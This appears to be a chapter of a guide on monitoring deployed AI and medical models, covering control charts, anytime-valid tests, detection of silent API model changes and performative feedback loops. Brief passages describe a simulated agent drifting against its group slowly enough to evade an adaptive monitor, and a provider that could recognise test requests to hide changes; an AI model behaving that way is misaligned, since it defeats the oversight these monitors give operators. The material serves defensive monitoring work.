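The textbook's average run lengths show which changes each chart is slow to detect. The last column is for a third type of chart, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which averages all measurements so far, giving recent ones more weight. Here each new value counts for 40% and the previous average for 60%.

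| Shift, in standard deviations | Fixed three-sigma limits | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the fixed limit and gives fewer false alarms. The gap is smaller for the shop's own counts, where the CUSUM takes about 10 mornings and the fixed limit about 27, because a higher error rate also makes the counts more variable and so more likely to reach the limit of twenty.

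The fixed limit detects large shifts faster than the CUSUM does. Many operators therefore run both charts and accept the false alarms from each, up to about one every 200 days with these settings. An EWMA is a reasonable compromise for operators who want only one chart. It nearly matches the CUSUM on small shifts and the fixed limit on large ones.

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta combines a fast and a slow detector to monitor its software for wasted computing power. On Meta's largest platform for running small programs, the fast detector runs every half hour and looks for increases of 3%. The slow one looks for increases of 0.005%, gathering four hours of data and then allowing six more hours to see whether the change lasts. Such small increases are worth catching because about 80 a year on that platform are between 0.005% and 0.01%, and together they would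 have wasted around 4,000 servers.

All these run lengths are calculated for a known baseline mean and standard deviation, but in practice operators have to estimate both. In the textbook's simulations, the estimated standard deviation is too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow and false alarms more frequent than planned. With 100 baseline measurements, the limits on one EWMA chart had to be about 15% wider to give a 90% chance of meeting the planned false-alarm rate. The wider limits slowed detection only slightly, so they seem worth using.

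A threshold tuned on one model may be useless on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM on conversations with GPT-4o-mini, then applied it unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another score caught more, 11 and 16 of 18, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where no drift had been introduced. When the shop changes its underlying model, it should reset its alarms from a new baseline.

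The score that a CUSUM adds up matters as much as its threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUMs to detect when a model starts making things up partway through an answer. A version that assumed the data followed a bell curve took 41 tokens to react, while a simple detector that judged each token alone took 31. A version that learned its score from examples took an average of 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught, at the same false-alarm rate as the simple detector.

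After restarting a process, an operator can also set the total to half the threshold instead of zero, so the chart starts closer to an alarm. This cuts the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, while false alarms come every 430 measurements on average instead of every 465.

### Two hundred metrics

False alarms become more frequent as the shop tracks more metrics. Suppose it grows and tracks 200, such as refusals, blank replies and delivery errors for each product line. If each metric gives a false alarm once in 370 days, the staff get 200/370, or 0.54, false alarms a day, so about every second day someone investigates a fault that doesn't exist.

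The database company MongoDB had a similar problem when testing its software for slowdowns. Daly, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions*, report that the company's first system flagged any result that moved by more than 10%. Over five months it produced 2,393 tickets, of which 24 were useful. It also missed real slowdowns, because no single percentage suited every test. Some results fluctuated by 20% on their own, while others were steady enough for a much smaller change to matter.

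MongoDB replaced the limit with change-point detection, which searches the whole history of a test for the point where the results before and after differ most. It then shuffles the results many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large. In three months the new system flagged 178 software versions for staff to examine, which led to 79 tickets. Detection was slower, though, because the method needs several results on each side of a change. Alerts typically arrived five or six days after the faulty code. The method also assumes that the noise on one day is unrelated to the noise on the next, so slow fluctuations in rented cloud servers still triggered false alerts.

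The shop can also control the false-alarm rate for all its metrics together. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerable rate by the number of metrics. For one false alarm a year or so overall, each of the 200 metrics may give one only every 74,000 days. The charts pay very different prices for this:

- With a fixed limit, the shop has to move from 3 to 4.35 standard deviations. The average wait for a one-sigma shift goes from 44 days to almost seven years.
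- With a CUSUM, the threshold has to go from 5 to about 10. The average wait goes from 10 days to 20.

Raising a CUSUM's threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. An operator with many metrics, who needs higher thresholds to limit the total number of false alarms, therefore has more reason to use it than an operator with one.

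If the shop can live with some wasted investigations, it can use a less strict method than Bonferroni and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It might, for example, allow one alarm in five to be false. It should also merge alarms that have one cause, as FBDetect does. If a server fault makes 40 metrics jump at once, the staff need only one report about it. Large systems need a lot of filtering. Yoon and colleagues report that with about 800,000 series to watch, ordinary change-point detection would have been wrong 99.7% of the time, mostly because of disturbances that went away on their own.

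### A baseline that moves

Even a well-tuned alarm can miss a large loss if its baseline moves with the system. Suppose the shop compares each release of its assistant with the one before and blocks any release that loses more than 0.5 points of accuracy. If five releases in a row each lose 0.4 points, all five pass, but accuracy falls from 95% to 93% and the assistant gives 40% more wrong answers than at the start.

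A rolling average has the same weakness. If the error rate rises by 0.1 points a week and the shop compares each week with the average of the previous four, the difference is always 0.25 points, even after a year, when the error rate has doubled.

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. When each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, the standard can fall with every approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software. Each proposed update lowered one measure of accuracy by 2.5 points and raised another by 1.25 points, and the next update did the reverse. When updates were compared with only the latest approved version, with a tolerance of 5 points, the software became clearly worse on both measures. Policies that compared each update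 with every version approved so far limited this decline.

The obvious remedy is to compare each release with a fixed baseline from a time when the system was known to work well. With the same 0.5-point limit, this comparison would have stopped the second of the shop's five releases, which was already 0.8 points below the baseline. The accumulated loss is also far easier to measure than each small one. Reliably detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 5.4% takes about 48,000 answers from each version, while a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200. A team with too few answers to detect each small loss may still be able to detect their sum.

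But a fixed baseline isn't enough. If the assistant has improved by three points since the baseline, a release can lose all three and still pass. In another of the medical simulations, where updates first improved and then fluctuated, comparing only with the original version worked about as badly as approving everything. The shop should therefore compare each release with both the previous one and the old baseline. *Creating a Virtuous Cycle in Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2021) describes a similar check that supplements the company's change-point detection, a monthly comparison with both the previous month and the last stable release.

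Alarms are harder to set for systems that are supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that learn from their surroundings. Charts with a fixed baseline raised alarms about legitimate learning, while charts with an adaptive baseline missed an agent that turned against the group slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor. If they are right, there is no formula for when to renew the baseline, so a person has to look at what has changed, decide whether to accept it, and record the decision.

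### Why a daily significance test goes wrong

A common alternative to a control chart is an ordinary significance test that triggers an alert whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm if the shop runs the test once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. If it tests each morning's answers separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 mornings is 79%.

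Many dashboards instead pool all the data since the last release. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 19% after ten tests and 37% after a hundred. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who repeats such a test for long enough will eventually get a false alarm about a stable model.

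Li (2026) measured the effect in a realistic setting in *Who Drifted*. The monitor checks a judge model for changes by regularly giving it answers that people have already graded, and tests after every new score whether the gap between the judge's grades and theirs has changed. With an ordinary test on a rolling window, which Li describes as standard industry practice, the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of the streams even though nothing had changed, and on 67% in a second dataset.

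Most commercial tools have the same weakness, because they use statistics that make no allowance for repeating the comparison every day. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that tools for monitoring language models have settled on two statistics, both of which compare one batch of data with another. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two distributions of a number, such as reply length. The Population Stability Index adds up the differences in the shares of categories, such as refusals and answers.

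### Tests that allow a look at any time

Some sequential tests, called anytime-valid, keep their stated error rate no matter how often the shop checks the data or when it decides to stop. They are easiest to understand as a betting game.

The shop starts with 1 coin and bets, before each of the assistant's answers, that the error rate has risen above 5%. A wrong answer multiplies its money by 1.6 and a right one by 0.968. If the error rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, because each answer multiplies the money by an average of 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968, which rounds to 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a player who starts a fair game with 1 coin has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. If the shop raises the alarm when it reaches 20 coins, the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor is therefore at most 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the shop waits for 100 coins.

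After a normal morning, with ten wrong answers out of 200, the shop has a quarter of its money left. After a morning with sixteen wrong answers, it has five times as much as before. If the assistant has drifted from the start, two mornings with sixteen wrong answers bring the shop to 25 coins and set off the alarm.

This simple version reacts slowly after a long quiet period. After ten normal mornings the shop has less than a millionth of a coin, and it would then need eleven bad mornings instead of two to raise an alarm. Better versions adjust the size of the bet to recent results, so they risk little while nothing happens. A CUSUM can use the same bets but top the money up to 1 coin whenever it falls below that. This keeps it quick after any quiet period, but Ville's guarantee no longer applies, and false alarms will eventually occur.

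In Li's experiment, the betting test gave false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams, compared with 75% and 67% for the repeated ordinary test. Li also compared it with a Page–Hinkley test tuned on 60 unchanged streams. When a newer judge model that scored slightly more generously replaced the old one, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on the first data set and 83% on the second, while the Page–Hinkley test detected it in 8% and 40%. With a stricter judge, the betting test detected the change in 97% and 100% of runs, and the Page–Hinkley test in 65% and 100%.

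These results don't show that CUSUMs are poor in general. The streams ended 900 items after the change, so an alarm that needed longer than that counted as a miss, and the Page–Hinkley test had only one tuning. The case against repeating an ordinary test is much stronger, because that method's failure follows from the mathematics and appeared on both data sets.

Li ran a similar test on the product itself, showing how to use anytime-valid tests with many metrics. The method runs a separate test for each pairing of a quality measure with a topic, 30 on the first data set, and raises the alarm threshold from 10 to 300 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 10%. In the main set-up, it caught 41 of 60 drops in quality confined to one topic, and 56 of 60 on the second data set. A single test on the average of all topics never caught a mild drop of this kind. To allow for errors in the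 baseline, the method tolerates losses of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can't catch a slow loss smaller than that.

Farran built an anytime-valid monitor for a different property, calibration. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. On a standard benchmark with three kinds of drift, the monitor detected changes about as often as the best existing methods. It took substantially longer to detect local drift, which affects only some of the inputs.

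The guarantee depends on a correct baseline. If the assistant's true error rate was 7% all along and the shop's baseline run happened to give 5%, a typical morning with fourteen wrong answers multiplies the shop's money by 1.7, and the alarm will go off without any drift. A harder mix of customer questions has the same effect. An alarm indicates that the error rate differs from what the shop assumed, and the staff still have to find out why.

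A limit on false alarms over a monitor's whole life is useful if the monitor starts afresh with each release. For one that runs for years on the same fixed probes, a CUSUM with a known rate of false alarms is simpler and recovers faster from quiet periods. Either is much better than a daily significance test, and the evidence from either can be combined with evidence from a follow-up test. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that combining exploratory and confirmatory results in this way preserves the guarantee. If the shop's daily probes have turned 1 coin into 8 and a new set of questions turns 1 coin into 3, it can multiply the two and raise the alarm at 24.

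## Detecting unannounced model changes from outside the company

The shop pays a provider to use the model behind its assistant. Its software sends each customer's question through the provider's API (application programming interface) and gets text back. The provider can change the model, its safety filters or the servers it runs on, but the shop sees only the answers. Researchers and regulators who test commercial models have the same problem. Cheap tests can now detect many such changes within about a day, but they don't show whether or how the model's behaviour has changed.

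### What a model name guarantees

Customers request a model by name. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently offers, while a snapshot name should always return the same version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documentation of nine providers. Five documented a snapshot name that customers can rely on, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind the API is the one tested in the published safety evaluations. DeepSeek has used the alias deepseek-chat for several successive versions of its model since May 2024.

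A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its alias stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared conversations with OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest from mid-August and early October 2025. Another AI model played a trusting user for 20 turns, starting from the same 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and similar themes, and a GPT-5 judge scored the replies. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones such as disagreeing by about ten to one. By October the balance had reversed. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because human graders, who scored only the October conversations, put the helpful behaviours at about 2.6 times the harmful ones. GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in the test set-up is unlikely to explain the change.

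OpenAI had documented that this alias follows the version used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's default model was updated on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a test in which the new version behaved as intended 92% of the time and the previous one 27%. The update probably caused the reversal, though nobody has shown that it did.

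Snapshot names are safer, but behaviour can still change under them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude identifier whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. One component of the bias it measured halved between test dates, while another stayed the same. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. When the researchers later tried to restore June's conditions by requesting maximum effort, it reasoned in every run. The weights may well not have changed, since the software around a model can also control how much it reasons.

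*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) provides a second, weaker case. It reports an experiment run on the same dated GPT-4o snapshot eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper concludes that only a silent update could explain this, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight exact zeros. An independent record of whether the model had changed between the two dates would have helped settle the question.

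Customers can't count on a warning either. In both cases that Facchini (2026) could check for *Auditing a Moving Target*, the provider had not kept to the notice period promised in its documents. The promised periods ranged from zero to six months across providers. Facchini tested models from five providers for bias by asking them to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less.

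### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return more than text. With each token they list the model's most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them, and the logarithm of each one's probability. A probability of 61% has a log probability of about −0.5, and one of 5% has a log probability of about −3. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes:

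1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. The prompt can be this simple because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and so its answers to almost everything.
2. Repeat the request, for example every hour. The numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because of the rounding effects that also make answers vary at temperature 0.
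3. Average each token's log probability over two periods, such as yesterday and today. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the missing token can't have scored higher.
4. For each token, take the size of the difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, *S*.
5. Find out how often chance alone would produce an *S* this large. Pool the replies from both periods, shuffle them into two new groups and calculate *S* again, many times over. The share of shuffles that give at least the original *S* is the p-value. Statisticians call this a permutation test.

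Suppose the shop collects four replies on Monday and four on Tuesday, and the model's list has three tokens.

| Token | Monday's replies | Average | Tuesday's replies | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.56, −0.58, −0.55, −0.55 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| "What" | −1.20, −1.17, −1.22, −1.21 | −1.20 | −1.10, −1.07, −1.12, −1.11 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
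| "It" | −3.00, −3.05, −2.96, −2.99 | −3.00 | −3.02, −3.07, −3.01, −3.06 | −3.04 | 0.04 |

*S* is (0.06 + 0.10 + 0.04)/3, or 0.067. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the days swapped give an *S* that large. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, below the usual 5% threshold.

The model's chance of answering "Hi" fell only from 61% to 57%. If the shop saw only the words, it would need about 3,000 replies from each day to detect that difference reliably. With log probabilities, it can detect the difference in eight replies because each reply contains the probabilities themselves, with only a little noise.

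### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open models. They made 58 altered copies of each model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The alterations increased in steps from barely changing the model to ruining it. The accuracy score below is the chance that an altered copy gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

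| Method | Prompts | Accuracy score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two accuracy scores overlap, so the overall lead over the algebra test may be partly luck. The costs differ by a factor of more than two thousand. Log-probability tracking could also reliably detect much smaller changes. It needed only a thousandth of a model's weights to be deleted, while the algebra test needed about a sixteenth and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

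### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The low cost made a large field study possible. For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year across the study. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 9 changes in 4.1 endpoint-years of observation, and OpenAI had none in 6.9.

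For this study, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the permutation test with a much stricter rule. They compared each 24-hour period with the one before, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would have missed the shop's change, which had an *S* of 0.067. So the study shows that large shifts occur, but not how common small ones are. The rule could also miss gradual changes because it compares only consecutive days, and they suggest trying a CUSUM.

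In June and July 2025, some of the providers were asked about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' records, nobody can tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were real updates. At least one was probably trivial. The tokens on the list changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

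Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Published weights therefore don't guarantee how a hosting company will run a model. The count isn't evidence that open models change more often than closed ones, because most of the endpoints were at companies that host open models.

### When the API returns only text

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, only 23% of the working endpoints did. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

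For some prompts, called border inputs, a model's top candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, rounding noise decides between them, so the answer varies from one request to the next. Even a small change to the model will usually break the near-tie, and the model then produces the same token every time. To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then sends five of them 50 times each as a baseline, and three more times each at every later check.

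Suppose each of five prompts gives "The" half the time and "I" the other half. An unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row on about a quarter of prompts, so one such result is not evidence of a change. If it happens on all five prompts in the same check, chance is a poor explanation, because an unchanged model would do that only about once in a thousand checks.

This method had an accuracy score of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best rival that also needs only text scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Customers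 who didn't read the changelog would have seen the same model name as before.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, though on some of these the tester has to pay for reasoning tokens at every check. The method fails if the model reasons first and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model generates.

### What an alarm leaves open

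These tests show that the output probabilities have changed, but not which behaviour has changed or whether customers would notice any difference. A new graphics chip can set off the same alarm as a retrained model. A test running on gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 would probably have raised an alarm over what seems to have been a large improvement.

An alarm doesn't identify who made the change either. If the shop buys access through a reseller, the cause could be the reseller, the hosting company or the model's developer. Other tests check only whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) compares the reseller's answers with those from the official API, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms on 16 controls without a substitution, but with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could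 still be as high as 17%. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases where only the model's reasoning effort had changed, from minimal to high, so a flag alone isn't enough evidence to accuse a reseller.

A model may have changed even if an outside test detects nothing. A provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token, or recognise the test's requests and answer them from a stored copy. Tests of the API may also miss changes to a provider's own app, such as the altered instructions given to xAI's Grok on the platform X in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI offered that API model as a way to evaluate the model in ChatGPT. Regulators therefore have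 to test the app directly to learn how it behaves with users.

### Pairing a change test with behaviour probes

A change test is cheap enough to run every hour but can't measure behaviour, while behaviour probes measure it but need many answers to detect a small change. The shop can therefore use the first to decide when to run the second:

1. Request a snapshot name where one exists, and record the name, date and settings with every stored answer.
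2. Run the change test every hour, with a limit strict enough for that many tests.
3. After an alarm, check the provider's changelog and run the full set of behaviour probes at the customers' settings.
4. Compare the results with the stored behaviour baseline, one behaviour at a time.
5. If the shop accepts the new version, start a new baseline for the change test but keep the old one for behaviour.

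The last step matters because the two baselines have different purposes. The change test needs the new version's probabilities as its baseline to detect the next change. The behaviour baseline records what the shop considers acceptable, which a provider's update doesn't alter.

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% takes 1,060 answers per probe. Probing daily would therefore take 387,000 answers a year, while probing once a month and after each alarm would take about 14,000, at the average rate of change in the field study. The monthly runs are still necessary because the change test can miss changes and doesn't cover the shop's own instructions or documents. The alarm also gives the shop a date for the change, so it can compare all its recent results from before that date with all those after it.

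An alarm is also a reason to run the probes with reasoning both on and off, because reasoning can keep drift from showing in the answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, drift hidden this way was still visible in the model's internal state. API users can't see that state, but a change test would probably have detected the altered weights.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using only behaviour tests. They found large differences in how the versions handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. But OpenAI had labelled these as separate versions, so the study couldn't show whether a model changes while its version label stays the same.

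### Public trackers

Some outsiders continuously measure the quality of commercial models and publish the results, but the cost makes this difficult. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench ran five models through a set of standard tests four times a day, and that its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

MarginLab, another tracker, runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a daily score has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 over four weeks (1,400 tasks). One day's low score is therefore weak evidence of a decline, much weaker than a month's. The tracker can warn programmers about a drop in coding ability, but the shop would learn little from it about refunds.

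Change tests cost far less. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes plans for a website with live results from the group's continuing measurements. Legal terms may be a greater obstacle to such projects than cost. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking or forbid some competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside testing.

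## When a system's own outputs distort the evidence about it

Real use is harder to score than probes, whose authors decide on the right answers beforehand. A hospital finds out whether a risk prediction was right only when the patient falls ill or stays well, and by then doctors may have acted on the prediction and changed the outcome. Anyone who monitors live use therefore has to judge the system by outcomes that may be known late or never, and that the system may have altered.

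### Answers that arrive late or never

Late answers lengthen the detection delay, as they do for the bank that waits up to three months for card disputes. Missing answers do more damage because they are rarely missing at random. Suppose a model examines photographs of moles from 1,000 people and recommends biopsies for 100. The biopsies find 60 cancers. Of the 900 people who don't get a biopsy, 20 also have cancer. The hospital's records show that the model caught 60 cancers out of 60, but it caught 60 out of 80. If the model drifts until it catches only 40 of the 80, the records will show 40 out of 40, at least until the missed cancers grow. Statisticians call this verification bias, and *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) traces descriptions of it back to 1983. The shop has the same problem when its assistant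 wrongly refuses a refund and the customer leaves without complaining.

The usual remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that the system passed over. If doctors took biopsies from 90 of the 900, each cancer they found would count as ten in the estimate. But they would expect to find only two, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate by ten, and biopsies hurt. Sampling suits the shop much better because it can read a few hundred refusals with little effort.

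Operators can watch the inputs while they wait for outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing separately for a change in the patient population and for a fall in the model's performance. The first test needs no outcomes, so a hospital can run it immediately. It can't replace the second, because it misses concept drift (a change in how inputs relate to outcomes) and can also flag harmless changes, such as an older patient population on which the model performs just as well.

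### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 surgical patients each have a 30% risk of infection, so 300 would be infected without treatment. Doctors respond by giving all 1,000 a drug that halves the risk, and 150 are infected. The monitor compares the 300 predicted infections with the 150 actual ones and flags the model as overpredicting by a factor of two. Chance can't explain the gap, since it would typically change the count by only about 14.

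If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will predict a 15% risk for similar patients. If the doctors give the drug only to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they will stop giving it to this group, and 300 of the next thousand will fall ill. Retraining on those records would bring the prediction back up to 30%, and the cycle could start again.

Treatment can also hide a real fault in the model. Suppose a new surgical technique doubles the untreated risk to 60%, and the drug still halves it. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 300 fall ill, as the model predicted. The monitor shows perfect calibration, although the model's estimate is half the true untreated risk.

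Researchers call this effect performativity. In medicine, a model whose warnings prevent the events it predicts is a "victim of its own success". *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a self-fulfilling prophecy, and illustrates the second with a model that gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its heart-lung machines for patients above 10%, so the patient does not get one and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. Better machines might have saved some of them, but the hospital could not learn this from its records, because no such patient gets one.

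Accuracy after deployment is a poor guide to whether a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding on treatment. If outcomes still match the predictions after doctors act on them, their decisions have not changed how often patients at each level of predicted risk fall ill. In some settings, a fall in the model's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign of benefit.

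The distortion can be large. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a model's accuracy stayed constant while its warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. The share of true cases it appeared to catch fell about 40% below the real figure, and the share of its warnings that appeared correct fell about 65% below the real figure.

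Developers of real systems face this problem too. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that there may be a performative effect on the fourth version, because family doctors could already see and act on the third version's scores.

An operator who doesn't know whether predictions change outcomes can sometimes test it. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning high and low predictions at random before any model goes into use, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome rates are *a* and *b*, each group needs about

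3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

people. For rates of 30% and 15% this gives 60. At that size the test detects the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance takes about 120 people per group. For rates of 30% and 28%, the formula gives nearly 4,000, so small effects will often go undetected. The test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. And few hospitals could ethically show doctors random predictions about sick patients, so it suits low-stakes uses better.

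### Monitoring designs that allow for treatment

Monitoring only the untreated patients, whose outcomes nobody has altered, can make an accurate model look wrong, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose they give the drug to the 800 patients who look sickest, whose true risk is 35%, and not to the 200 who look well, whose risk is 10%. The model's figure of 30% is still right on average, but only 20 of the 200 untreated patients fall ill, so the model appears to overpredict by a factor of three. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that monitoring only untreated patients can increase false alarms, and that the bias shifts as doctors' trust in the model changes. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) also rejects untreated patients as a substitute for a randomly chosen comparison group.

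Feng and colleagues compared better designs for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Doctors can schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one, and the model predicts the risk under each option. The hospital can monitor one of three things:

- Average accuracy, meaning how often patients whom the model expects to return do return, and how often those it expects to stay away do so.
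- The same accuracy within groups of patients chosen in advance.
- Overconfidence, meaning predictions closer to 0% or 100% than the true rate in any group.

For each, the hospital can either let doctors decide on follow-up freely or assign it at random with known probabilities.

| What the hospital monitors | Who gets follow-up | What the design assumes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, uncorrected | Doctors decide | Treatment does not depend on the prediction | Alarms come too often or too late |
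| Average accuracy | Random | Every patient could get either option | Continued randomisation |
| Average accuracy | Doctors decide | Every patient could get either option; records hold everything that affected both the decision and the outcome | A preliminary study of how doctors decide |
| Accuracy by group | Random | Every patient could get either option | Randomisation, and enough data to set a limit for each group |
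| Accuracy by group | Doctors decide | Every patient could get either option; complete records | A preliminary study, and enough data to set a limit for each group |
| Overconfidence | Random | Nothing further | Randomisation, and alarms that are harder to interpret |
| Overconfidence | Doctors decide | Complete records | Alarms that are harder to interpret |

The accuracy designs use weighting to correct for treatment. If patients of one kind have a 20% chance of follow-up, each one who gets it counts as five. The method fails when doctors never schedule follow-up for a certain kind of patient, because there is nobody to count. This is more likely with an accurate model, since doctors tend to follow it closely.

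The overconfidence designs need no weights, because they compare each outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received. In the infection example, the model would predict a 30% risk without the drug and 15% with it, so the 150 infections among treated patients would match the prediction. If the untreated risk doubled, 300 treated patients would be infected, twice the number predicted, and the monitor would raise an alarm. But the monitor is sensitive and may also raise an alarm because the model was badly calibrated for some small group from the start, so the hospital may need to recalibrate the model before using this design.

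Feng and colleagues ran CUSUM versions of these designs on simulated patients whose true risks suddenly moved by 10 or 20 points. The uncorrected monitor was the fastest to detect changes that affected everyone, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped on deployment, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the corrected designs, the overconfidence monitors consistently detected the most changes. Randomisation helped only when the change affected patients who got follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected those without follow-up, because it moved patients out of that group.

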